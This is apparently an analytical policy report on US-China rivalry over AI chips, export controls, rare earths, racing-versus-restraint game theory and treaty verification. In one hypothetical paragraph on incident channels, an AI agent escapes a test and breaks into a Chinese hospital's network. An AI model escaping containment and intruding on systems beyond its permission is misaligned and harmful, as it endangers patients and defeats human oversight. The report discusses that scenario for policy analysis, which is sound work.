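China is much weaker in lithography. Chinese foundries can't buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, so SMIC, the largest of them, uses older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines and exposes the same layer several times to print finer patterns. Every extra exposure takes time and can introduce errors. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips.

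China has started to make its own deep ultraviolet (DUV) chipmaking machines. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) reports plans to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. ASML makes about 130 a year (James, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, 2026). The Chinese machines need more testing and don't match ASML's, so for now they are mostly a backup in case Western governments stop companies from servicing the foreign ones.

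A Chinese EUV machine is further off. In October 2026 the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed a prototype light source that produces 15 watts, while a commercial machine needs hundreds. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) puts the light source three to five years from mass production. The light source is only one component of the machine. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) cites experts who doubt that China can develop a viable machine within ten years. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, suspects that China publicises its prototypes partly to persuade Washington that the restrictions are pointless.

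Yield, the share of chips that work, falls quickly as chips get larger. If a factory gets 70% good chips at 137 square millimetres, the size of one of Huawei's phone chips, the same density of defects leaves about 35% good at 400 square millimetres and 12% at 800. This is probably why Huawei built the Ascend 950 from two pieces of about 400 square millimetres, although its previous AI chip used larger pieces. SMIC also takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend chip, against three for similar processes at TSMC, according to JP Morgan estimates cited by Tom's Hardware. Still, the research firm SemiAnalysis forecast in 2025 that SMIC would soon have enough capacity for Huawei's needs, with advanced production growing from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027.

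Huawei's main constraint now is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before American controls took effect. Huawei's leading AI chip of 2025 contained memory from Samsung or SK Hynix and processors from TSMC, so much of that year's apparently Chinese output was made abroad. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. It estimates that only 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips this year will contain Chinese HBM, while half will use a slower kind of memory.

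CXMT, China's biggest memory maker, planned in October to start producing HBM3E, a recent generation of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), even though only 20% to 30% of its chips worked, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, according to Reuters' sources cited in *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026). One source said CXMT's version performed more like the previous generation. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume in late November. The shortage has pushed up prices. TrendForce reports that Huawei's Ascend 950PR, the version with slower memory, now costs more than 80,000 yuan, up from around 60,000 at the start of the year.

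Programming software is the other weak point. CANN, Huawei's alternative to Nvidia's CUDA, is still years behind it. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips with help from Huawei's engineers, but failed to complete a run and went back to Nvidia. However, export controls have sent Huawei many demanding customers, and software improves when such customers find its faults.

Epoch AI's forecasts depend heavily on memory.

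| Year and assumption | Huawei, in H100-equivalents | Nvidia, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 2026, memory from all sources | 880,000 | 23 million |
| 2028, Chinese HBM only | About 1 million | Nearly 100 million |
| 2028, with ten times as much smuggled HBM as Chinese | About 11 million | Nearly 100 million |
| 2030, very fast growth in Chinese HBM | 12 to 18 million | Nearly 100 million, if output stops growing in 2028 |

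These are rough estimates, and Huawei sometimes beats expectations. It has brought forward the training version of its next chip by nine months, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026), although it also admits that it can't make enough chips to meet demand. Epoch AI expects the weakness of each chip to become the bigger problem as Chinese memory becomes more plentiful. Huawei hopes to solve that by stacking two layers of circuits, a technique it calls LogicFolding, but its first AI chip of this kind is due in 2030, while Nvidia expects to stack better circuits in 2028.

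### More chips and more electricity

A company can make up for weaker chips by using more of them. Matching 100,000 of Nvidia's B300s in low-precision arithmetic would take 675,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DTs, because each B300 does 6.75 times as much. The prices below are Epoch AI's rough figures. The power figures assume that each B300, with its share of the data centre, draws two kilowatts, and that Huawei's chips use 2.5 times as much energy for the same work, the ratio Rhodium Group found for an earlier Huawei system.

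| | Nvidia B300 | Ascend 950DT |
|---|---|---|
| Chips needed | 100,000 | 675,000 |
| Cost of the chips | $4 billion | $13.5 billion |
| Power | 200 megawatts | 500 megawatts |
| Share of the maker's 2026 output | Under 2% | 45% |

China could easily supply the extra electricity. The additional 300 megawatts come to about 2.6 terawatt-hours a year, which would cost roughly $160 million at six cents a kilowatt-hour, and China generates around 10,000 terawatt-hours a year. The extra chips cost $9.5 billion, which a determined government could also pay.

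The approach fails when Huawei runs out of chips to sell. To match 100,000 Nvidia chips, which Nvidia makes in about six days, the Chinese company would need almost half of all the Ascend chips Huawei makes this year. That is nearly three times as many as could be built with Chinese-made HBM. It would probably need still more, because chips in a larger cluster spend longer waiting for data from one another. If they spent a fifth of their time waiting, the company would need about 844,000 chips. Huawei is good at connecting chips and plans systems of 8,192, but distant chips in such a system share links that can get congested.

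Huawei's chips compare better on cost when a company runs a finished model instead of training one. Speed then often depends on how fast a chip reads its memory, and the 950DT reads at half the speed of Nvidia's B300 for about half the price. Two 950DTs can therefore replace one B300 for this work, so 200,000 would replace 100,000 B300s at the same $4 billion. Chinese chips could end up running much of the AI that people use, while developers still wanted Nvidia's for training.

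### Did the controls build the industry?

Jensen Huang and other critics argue that the controls gave Huawei a guaranteed market. A Chinese developer who could buy Nvidia's chips freely would seldom choose slower ones with worse software. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei expected about $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year and that Huang has said Nvidia's share in China has "dropped to zero". Huawei's Eric Xu says that Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's there (ServerNews, *Глава Huawei*, 2026). Shares in Huawei's suppliers rose sharply after the November rule, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chip Stocks Rally as US Export Curbs Spur Demand*, so investors seem to agree that the controls increase demand for Chinese chips.

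Some of the evidence for this view is weaker than it looks. *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026) links the boom partly to American controls and reports that CXMT's revenue rose 613% in a year. But CXMT's chief executive attributed the growth to new capacity and to high memory prices during a shortage, which would have helped the company even without controls on AI chips.

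The opposing view is that Beijing wanted its own chip industry anyway, and that the controls bought the United States time. Huawei released the first version of CANN in 2018, four years before the controls of October 2022. China's national chip fund raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. The 2019 round was 47% larger than the first, and the 2024 round was 69% larger than the second, so funding grew faster after the controls but was already high. The 2019 round is a poor baseline, though, because Washington had already begun to restrict Huawei and ZTE by then. A full test would compare China's output of advanced chips before and after 2022 with what it would have made without the controls, which nobody can observe.

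American export controls don't cover most of the equipment for bonding one chip on top of another, and Chinese companies import a lot of it. Yet the Chinese toolmaker Naura launched its own bonding machine in March 2026. This suggests that China replaces foreign suppliers even when they are willing to sell, though fear of future controls could also explain the launch.

In July 2025, soon after Washington allowed sales of the H20 again, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to answer claims that the chip contained backdoors. That September, the *Financial Times* reported that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip designed for China. If Beijing had wanted only computing power, it would have accepted the chips. It may have long wanted independence from American suppliers, or it may have learned to want it after being cut off. Chinese companies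 kept smuggling and renting Nvidia's chips, so much of the demand for Ascend comes from the two governments' policies rather than from users' preferences.

Export controls on chips and on the means of making them have different effects, though both sides often treat them as a single policy. Refusing to sell China H200s sends customers to Huawei, while refusing to sell it EUV machines or HBM limits how many customers Huawei can serve. As long as Huawei can sell everything it makes at rising prices, another customer increases its profits but not its short-run output. Allowing H200 sales would therefore do little to slow Huawei now, but might do more around 2028, when it has enough memory to need buyers. So far, export controls have helped build a second supplier but have also kept it small. Ma (2026), in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, cites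 industry observers who call the shift to Chinese chips irreversible whatever Washington does. They may well be right about the direction, but how fast the shift will happen remains unclear.

### Rare earths and other minerals

Besides building its own chips, China can restrict exports of minerals that other countries need. It mines most of the world's rare earths and refines over 90% of them, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). These 17 metals go into the strong magnets in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. China also restricts exports of gallium and germanium, which chipmakers use.

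| Measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Licences for seven rare earths (April 2025) | In force |
| Controls on five more rare earths, and on foreign goods that contain Chinese ones (October 2025) | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States (2024) | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Ban on exports of goods with military uses to American military users (2024) | In force |

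Beijing imposed its October 2025 controls soon after BIS extended its trade restrictions to companies owned by blacklisted firms. Presidents Trump and Xi then met in South Korea, and each government suspended its newest measure for a year. Beijing also suspended its 2024 ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that on 9 November 2026 Beijing extended the pause on its October 2025 controls by two months while the two sides negotiated a longer deal.

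A week later BIS announced its rule on remote access to chips. On 17 November China's commerce ministry said the rule went against what the two presidents had agreed, and that China would take counter-measures if Washington insisted "on going its own way" (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)). Yet on 24 November the ministry extended the suspension of its gallium and germanium ban. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) quotes a Chinese trade researcher who called this a sign of goodwill. The News International's *China makes fresh move on critical minerals in US trade war* (2026) describes it as an attempt to avoid escalation after another meeting between the presidents. The threat of 17 November remains unresolved because the ministry didn't say what the counter-measures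 would be or when they would start.

### Deterrence and escalation

When each side controls something the other needs, both have a reason to hold back. Suppose Washington values a new chip restriction at 5 units and would lose 8 if China cut off minerals in response. It should hold back if it puts the chance of retaliation above five in eight. The events of autumn 2025 fit this reasoning well, but deterrence only kept the division from getting worse. It didn't reverse much of it, since the main chip controls and the April 2025 licences stayed in force.

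It didn't prevent the remote access rule a year later. Washington may have expected Beijing to protect the truce, or may have thought it was only closing a gap in its existing rules. Beijing called the rule a breach of the presidents' agreement. Such misunderstandings are likely when neither side has published a list of the measures that would end the truce, and two-month suspensions give the two governments frequent chances to quarrel.

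Chokepoints also deter less as the other side finds substitutes. If new mines and refineries, such as those that Pax Silica promotes, reduced the American loss in the example from 8 units to 4, even certain retaliation would no longer deter Washington. Beijing would then have a reason to use its minerals as leverage while they still mattered. Washington faces the same temptation with memory and lithography, though it probably has more time if the experts are right about EUV. Mutual dependence is therefore most stable when both sides expect it to last, but each is spending heavily to end its own dependence.

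Retaliation can also hurt third parties. The suspended October 2025 controls would apply to goods made in other countries from Chinese rare earths, much as American rules still apply to a chip when its owner resells it. A European magnet maker could need Beijing's permission to sell to an American customer, and countries would be ranked by their access to minerals as well as chips.

### If Huawei exports its chips

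Huawei has exported few AI chips so far, but it wants to compete with Nvidia abroad, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). Even a small share of its output could meet significant foreign demand. A Malaysian company seeking the equivalent of 5,000 H100s would need about 10,000 Ascend 950DTs, less than 1% of Huawei's output this year. A country seeking as much computing power as the Diffusion Rule's national cap allowed would need about 100,000, or 7%. Beijing could easily spare the first amount, but the second would leave somewhat fewer chips for Chinese developers.

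Sales like these would mostly help countries in the middle of the American ranking. Washington couldn't limit Malaysia's computing power to much less than China was willing to supply, and Malaysia could use an offer from Huawei to seek better terms from BIS. Countries that wanted the most powerful clusters would still need Nvidia. American officials would also try to discourage buyers. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Ascend chips could break American export rules, because Huawei had probably used American technology to make them.

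China would also have to rank its customers, since every chip Huawei exported would be one fewer for a Chinese laboratory. It might favour WAICO members, or countries with minerals or ports it wanted. Buyers would have to consider whether Huawei could deliver replacements in three years. As long as Huawei depends partly on hoarded or smuggled memory, Washington can still disrupt its deliveries by policing companies in South Korea and Taiwan.

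## Whether rivals can cooperate while access is unequal

On 19 November 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and Xi asked for closer coordination to keep AI under human control. The American rule on remote access to chips took effect the same day. Beijing had threatened to retaliate, but the meeting went ahead. So the two governments can discuss AI's dangers while they fight over access to chips. It is harder to say whether they can agree to anything that requires either to give up an advantage.

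### Two governments and a dozen companies

An agreement to limit a dangerous kind of AI has to include everyone who could build it. That is now two governments and perhaps a dozen companies, whereas the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty needed more than 180 members. Their data centres are large, the chipmakers know roughly how many chips they have sold, and each government has legal authority over its own developers. If fifty countries could train a frontier model, any one of them could ruin the agreement.

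This advantage will not last indefinitely, because better training methods keep reducing the number of chips a country needs to match today's best models. People who want a small agreement between the leading powers therefore have a reason to hurry.

Concentration also gives the leader less reason to sign a treaty. Chatham House, a London think tank, argues that the United States has no incentive to constrain its AI companies by treaty when it can regulate them at home. The order against Fable 5 fits this argument, since Washington shut down the model within hours without needing anyone's agreement. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who also leads the AI talks with Beijing, seems unlikely to give up much of a lead for the sake of safety, since Zhang quotes him as saying that "the biggest risk to AI is China getting ahead of us".

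The country with less computing power has its own reasons for distrust. According to Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, in DigiChina's expert forum *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Chinese officials first suspected that Anthropic's limited release of Mythos in April 2026 was hype or a pretext for keeping China out. They later worried that American firms would build powerful hacking tools, deny them to China and leave Chinese telecoms and logistics networks exposed. Being excluded thus made Beijing suspicious of American talk about safety, but also gave it a good reason to want an agreement.

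### A game of restraint and racing

This example uses invented numbers to show how a lead affects an agreement. Suppose a leader and a follower each choose either to race or to show restraint by testing models thoroughly and delaying risky ones. AI brings benefits worth 10 units, which the two sides divide according to how far ahead the leader is.

If both race, the leader gets 6 units of benefit and the follower 4 when the lead is small, or 8 and 2 when it is large. A side that races alone takes 2 more units from the other. If both hold back, the leader's share moves halfway towards 5, because copying known methods is quicker than inventing new ones and the follower catches up somewhat. Each side that races also raises the risk of an accident, which lowers each side's expected benefit by 1 unit.

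| Choices | Small lead (leader, follower) | Large lead (leader, follower) |
|---|---|---|
| Both show restraint | 5.5, 4.5 | 6.5, 3.5 |
| Only the leader races | 7, 1 | 9, −1 |
| Only the follower races | 3, 5 | 5, 3 |
| Both race | 4, 2 | 6, 0 |

When the lead is small, the race is a textbook prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had both held back. When the lead is large, the follower loses by cheating on a deal, because it gets 3 units instead of 3.5. The leader gains a lot by cheating, and a deal that holds gives it only half a unit more than an open race.

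Verification changes these calculations. Let v be the chance that one side catches the other cheating early enough to start racing too. A cheater then expects:

v × (payoff if both race) + (1 − v) × (payoff from racing alone)

A side keeps the deal if this is no more than it gets when both sides show restraint. The next table gives the lowest v that meets this condition.

| Lead | Accident cost for each side that races | Needed to hold the leader | Needed to hold the follower |
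|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 | 50% | 17% |
| Large | 1 | 83% | None |
| Small | 0.5 | 80% | 40% |
| Large | 0.5 | No level is enough | None |

Inspectors would have to be better at catching the United States than at catching China. Most people in Washington probably do not see the problem this way. In the bottom row, inspection cannot help because the leader prefers an open race to a deal that everyone keeps. The leader's view of the danger therefore matters at least as much as the quality of inspection, and a frightening model such as Mythos could help an agreement more than better monitoring would.

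Much depends on the assumption that restraint narrows the gap. If the deal instead froze the split at 8 to 2, the leader would like it much better, and a 33% chance of detection would be enough to keep both sides from cheating. But the follower would get only 2 units instead of 3.5. A treaty that fixed each country's computing power at today's level would be such a deal, and Beijing could reasonably suspect that its main purpose was to keep China second.

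*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a more formal model with more encouraging results about large leads. Competing teams choose how much safety to sacrifice for speed, and a team that is far enough ahead can be careful without any agreement. Surprisingly, the danger grows as the teams learn more about each other's capabilities, because teams that know the race is close take more risks. Inspectors could therefore do harm by reporting only how close a rival is, though they would help by confirming that the rival is keeping its word.

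Probably no American company has a large enough lead to allow such caution. Chinese models are months behind, and the leading American developers are often closer to one another than that. A company that paused for three months might stay ahead of Moonshot but still lose its customers to an American competitor.

### Four proposals and their weak points

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants democracies to gain a clear advantage in powerful AI, even if only a temporary one, before they share its benefits. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) he proposed that they form a coalition, which he called an "entente", to secure their supply chain, build quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from their adversaries. The coalition would use military superiority to exert pressure, and would offer a share in AI's benefits to more and more countries in return for their support,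 until even its adversaries did better by accepting than by competing.

The plan gives rival governments a strong reason to race, steal or attack before the lead becomes decisive, if they expect the coalition to isolate them and then offer terms. To be safe from this, Amodei's coalition would need a lead much longer than a few months. In his reply, *The Hopium Wars* (2024), the physicist Max Tegmark argues that nobody knows how to control AI as powerful as the coalition would be racing to build, so the winner might lose control of it.

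In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state that sees a rival making a bid for AI dominance will sabotage it, and that both sides will hold back because they know this. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The sabotage could begin with spying and covert interference in a training run, continue with cyberattacks on power plants or cooling systems, and end with missile strikes on data centres. They recommend that states make this escalation ladder clear to one another and build their data centres far from cities.

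In the game, sabotage that reduced the payoff from racing alone from 9 to 6 for a leader with a large lead would make racing worse than restraint, without any need for inspectors. But unlike a nuclear attack, which is unmistakable, a bid for AI dominance may look like ordinary business. Much of the progress comes from better methods, which satellites can't detect. METR relied on Anthropic's internal data to estimate how fast the company's models were improving, and a foreign intelligence service would have to make the same judgement without such data. If it guessed wrong, it might bomb a data centre that was serving office workers, and the target's government would be very unlikely to accept this as routine deterrence.

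Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) takes its name from Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's offer of civilian nuclear technology. O'Keefe, a legal scholar, wants the United States and its allies to make three commitments: to regulate frontier AI at home, to share the benefits of safe AI widely, especially with countries that would otherwise miss out, and to coordinate to stop outsiders from undercutting the first two commitments. The tools would include export controls on chips and cloud computing.

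This would give countries in the middle of the American ranking a reason to accept the rules, which they lack now. But a country that signed up would depend on chip deliveries over many years, and Washington has often reversed its chip policy. O'Keefe's commitments could make supply more predictable if Congress wrote them into law. They would do less about China, which has little reason to join a club whose members enforce their rules partly by denying chips to outsiders.

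The United Nations offers the most inclusive approach. Its High-level Advisory Body on AI found in *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) that 118 countries belonged to none of seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN. It recommended a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue and a fund to help poorer countries build capacity. Rules that a handful of rich countries write may look illegitimate to other governments, which have less reason to enforce rules they didn't help write.

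Chatham House gives the main argument against relying on such bodies. The UN generally cannot overrule a powerful state on technology, its budget has been cut, and it often negotiates by consensus, so its texts include only what the least willing member will accept. This is a convincing objection to the UN as a regulator of frontier models, but a much weaker one to a panel that only has to report what scientists know.

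### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, where the Americans complained about China's misuse of AI and the Chinese about American restrictions. Six months later, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also agreed that both countries should develop military AI prudently, but neither government offered any way to check compliance.

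Distrust was high when President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) describes a memo in which the White House accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI. The two sides discussed a protocol on AI safety, and Lee thinks the interest in one was at least partly due to Mythos. Fudan University (2026) credits the summit with moving AI into a more pragmatic framework for strategic dialogue. That description is generous, since the summit created no AI channel, though it did make the later talks easier.

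When Xi visited Washington in September, the Chinese and US governments agreed to hold a regular AI Dialogue on risks and benefits and to establish a channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) puts AI seventh on its list. Separately, the two countries' armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

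The two governments used different names for the technology. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that, according to the White House, both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese text, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints beside the American one, uses "AI" throughout. The difference is trivial in itself, but the two governments need to agree on what counts as an "SI incident" if they are to have a channel for such incidents.

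They have published no such definition. Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Nearly two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that it was still unclear who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

Suppose an American company's AI agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese hospital's network. A quick warning would help the hospital and might stop Beijing from treating the break-in as an attack. But it would also reveal that an American model could do this, and roughly how. Without an agreed threshold for sending warnings, officials would have to weigh this during the incident, and they would probably send the warning late.

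An AI channel between rival governments will need officials on both sides who are allowed to answer it when relations are tense. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, when one of Khrushchev's messages took nearly twelve hours to receive and decode. The new equipment fixed the delay because both leaders wanted to talk. But in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

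Bessent had larger hopes for the Dialogue. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in a speech on 10 November he said he expected the two countries to exchange their best practices for testing advanced models before release. It is unclear how far the two countries got with this. The Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting nine days later, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention a session of the Dialogue.

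It does not mention a military agreement either. Bessent announced one the next day, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said both that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The first version would cover a missile-defence system that fires at an incoming rocket within seconds, but the second probably would not. The Chinese account includes only Xi's general call to keep AI under human control. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. The 2024 statement covered much less, but both governments endorsed the same commitment.

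Trump's remarks at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen show that there may be little room for anything stronger. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) reports that he opposed "any form of robust regulation". The Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) reports that he opposed "globalist regulation" in the same speech. One of the two probably misheard him. He left room for a deal between two governments if he said "globalist", but very little if he said "robust". The presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

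### Military summits and the UN

A separate series of summits on responsible military AI began in the Netherlands in 2023. Each produced a non-binding text, and the great powers have gradually stopped signing.

| Summit | Countries that endorsed the text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | More than 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 | Yes | No |
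| A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 present | No | No |

The Hague text was a modest call to action. At A Coruña, the organisers later asked governments to endorse 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI weapons, clear chains of command, and thorough testing. The Dutch defence minister described the governments' position as a prisoner's dilemma, because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrain themselves while their adversaries went ahead. Support fell as the texts became more specific. The change of administration in Washington must also explain part of the American refusal, so the table is only weak evidence that specific rules discourage governments from signing.

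The split between the United States and China at the UN is more recent. In 2024 each co-sponsored the other's AI resolution in the General Assembly, which adopted both the American one, on safe AI, and the Chinese one, on helping poorer countries build AI capacity. In August 2025 the Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, two of the advisory body's recommendations. When the Assembly voted on the panel's 40 members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against.

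The panel can work without Washington's approval, and American scientists sit on it in a personal capacity. It summarises research without prescribing policy, and its mandate excludes military AI. The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026. Neither body can inspect a data centre or require a company to disclose anything. They may be most useful for giving governments outside the two blocs an assessment of AI's risks that comes from neither Washington nor a company with a commercial interest.

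### Why some topics survive rivalry

The United States and China have kept human control of nuclear weapons, crisis communication and the exchange of testing methods on their agenda despite their dispute over chips. Cooperating in these areas barely changes either country's position relative to the other. No president wants a machine to start a nuclear war, so both countries would probably keep nuclear weapons under human control even without a treaty. A country that warns the other about an AI agent it can no longer control protects itself from mistaken retaliation.

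Testing methods are riskier to share. Two laboratories can compare how they look for dangerous abilities without exchanging model weights, but a very good test of whether a model can find flaws in software is also partly a guide to finding them. Officials may therefore share their general procedures and keep their best tests to themselves.

The list omits limits on training, access to weights, distillation and chips. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the dispute over AI chips and export controls was still unresolved after the meeting. Bessent said that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition". That is probably why both sides could accept it, but it is also a reason to doubt that it will change what either side builds.

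Chatham House expects that a substantial system of governance may come only after a crisis, when doing nothing is worse for governments than coordinating. The events of 2026 partly support this. Mythos harmed nobody in China, but it scared officials there into discussing cyber risks in practical terms, and an incident channel followed within months. Paul Triolo, also of the Asia Society, suggests in DigiChina's forum that Washington should consider letting China use models like Mythos for defence. China would then be safer from hackers and might trust American warnings more. But Washington would have to trust Beijing to use the models only for defence.

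### What inspectors would need to see

A promise to notify the other side needs little checking, but a limit on training would need a great deal, because a government that kept the limit while its rival cheated could lose its position within months. Inspectors would have to find out where the chips are and what they are being used for.

Yonadav Shavit set out one method in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), named after a Google DeepMind model:

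1. Each chip occasionally stores a short fingerprint of the weights it is working on.
2. The owner keeps a record of the training run, including its data and code.
3. Inspectors take a sample of chips, read the fingerprints and repeat small parts of the training to check that the record is genuine.
4. Someone tracks chips from the factory onwards, so that the owner can't use a secret set.

Sampling chips is the easy part of an inspection. If a country declares a million chips and uses 20,000 of them for a forbidden run, an inspector who picks 150 at random has a 95% chance of picking at least one of those 20,000. In the game, an 83% chance of detection is enough to keep a leader with a large lead to the agreement, and that requires picking only 89 chips. These figures assume that every check works perfectly, but they suggest that inspectors could learn a lot from very few chips.

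Undeclared chips are a much bigger problem. Random checks of the million declared chips would not detect a hidden cluster, and the processors missing from Megaspeed's sites might alone be enough for a very large training run. Because of smuggling, nobody could give inspectors a reliable list of the chips now in China. Inspectors might have to start with new chips and wait several years for the old ones to wear out or become outdated.

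According to Chatham House, China cannot accept an agreement that gives third parties access to confidential weights and training processes. It would also distrust monitoring functions in American chips, since its internet regulator has already questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors. Washington would have similar doubts about fingerprints from Huawei chips.

The United States has been less explicit, but its position rules out much the same things. It rejects global governance of AI, and nothing in the November rule suggests that the country would trade chip controls for inspections. Its companies also guard their secrets, and Anthropic is unlikely to show the evidence it redacted from METR's assessment to an inspector who might report to Beijing. Neither country is likely to let foreigners into data centres that serve its armed forces or intelligence agencies.

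Engineers might get around some of these refusals. Inspectors could put a sealed computer in the owner's building, let it compare the fingerprints with the training record, and take away only a yes or a no, so the weights would never leave. But both governments would have to trust the computer, which probably means building it together, and it would need years of testing against people trying to cheat it.

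Cooperation could start less ambitiously, as it did in the Cold War. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their first limits on nuclear missiles without on-site inspections. They limited launchers rather than warheads because satellites could count missile silos but could not see warheads. Inspectors came only with a later treaty, in 1987. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a limit on the size or power supply of the largest data centres, which each side could check from space without seeing the other's model weights.

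Such a limit on power would still leave small rented or smuggled clusters uncounted, and it would weaken quickly. If methods improve tenfold a year, a data centre that just met the limit in 2027 could do as much in 2028 as ten such data centres could in 2027, with no increase in electricity per centre. In the 1990s, Washington could keep its limits on computer exports up to date by raising them, which exporters were happy to accept. But negotiators would have to keep lowering a limit on power, against the wishes of every company that had already built up to it.
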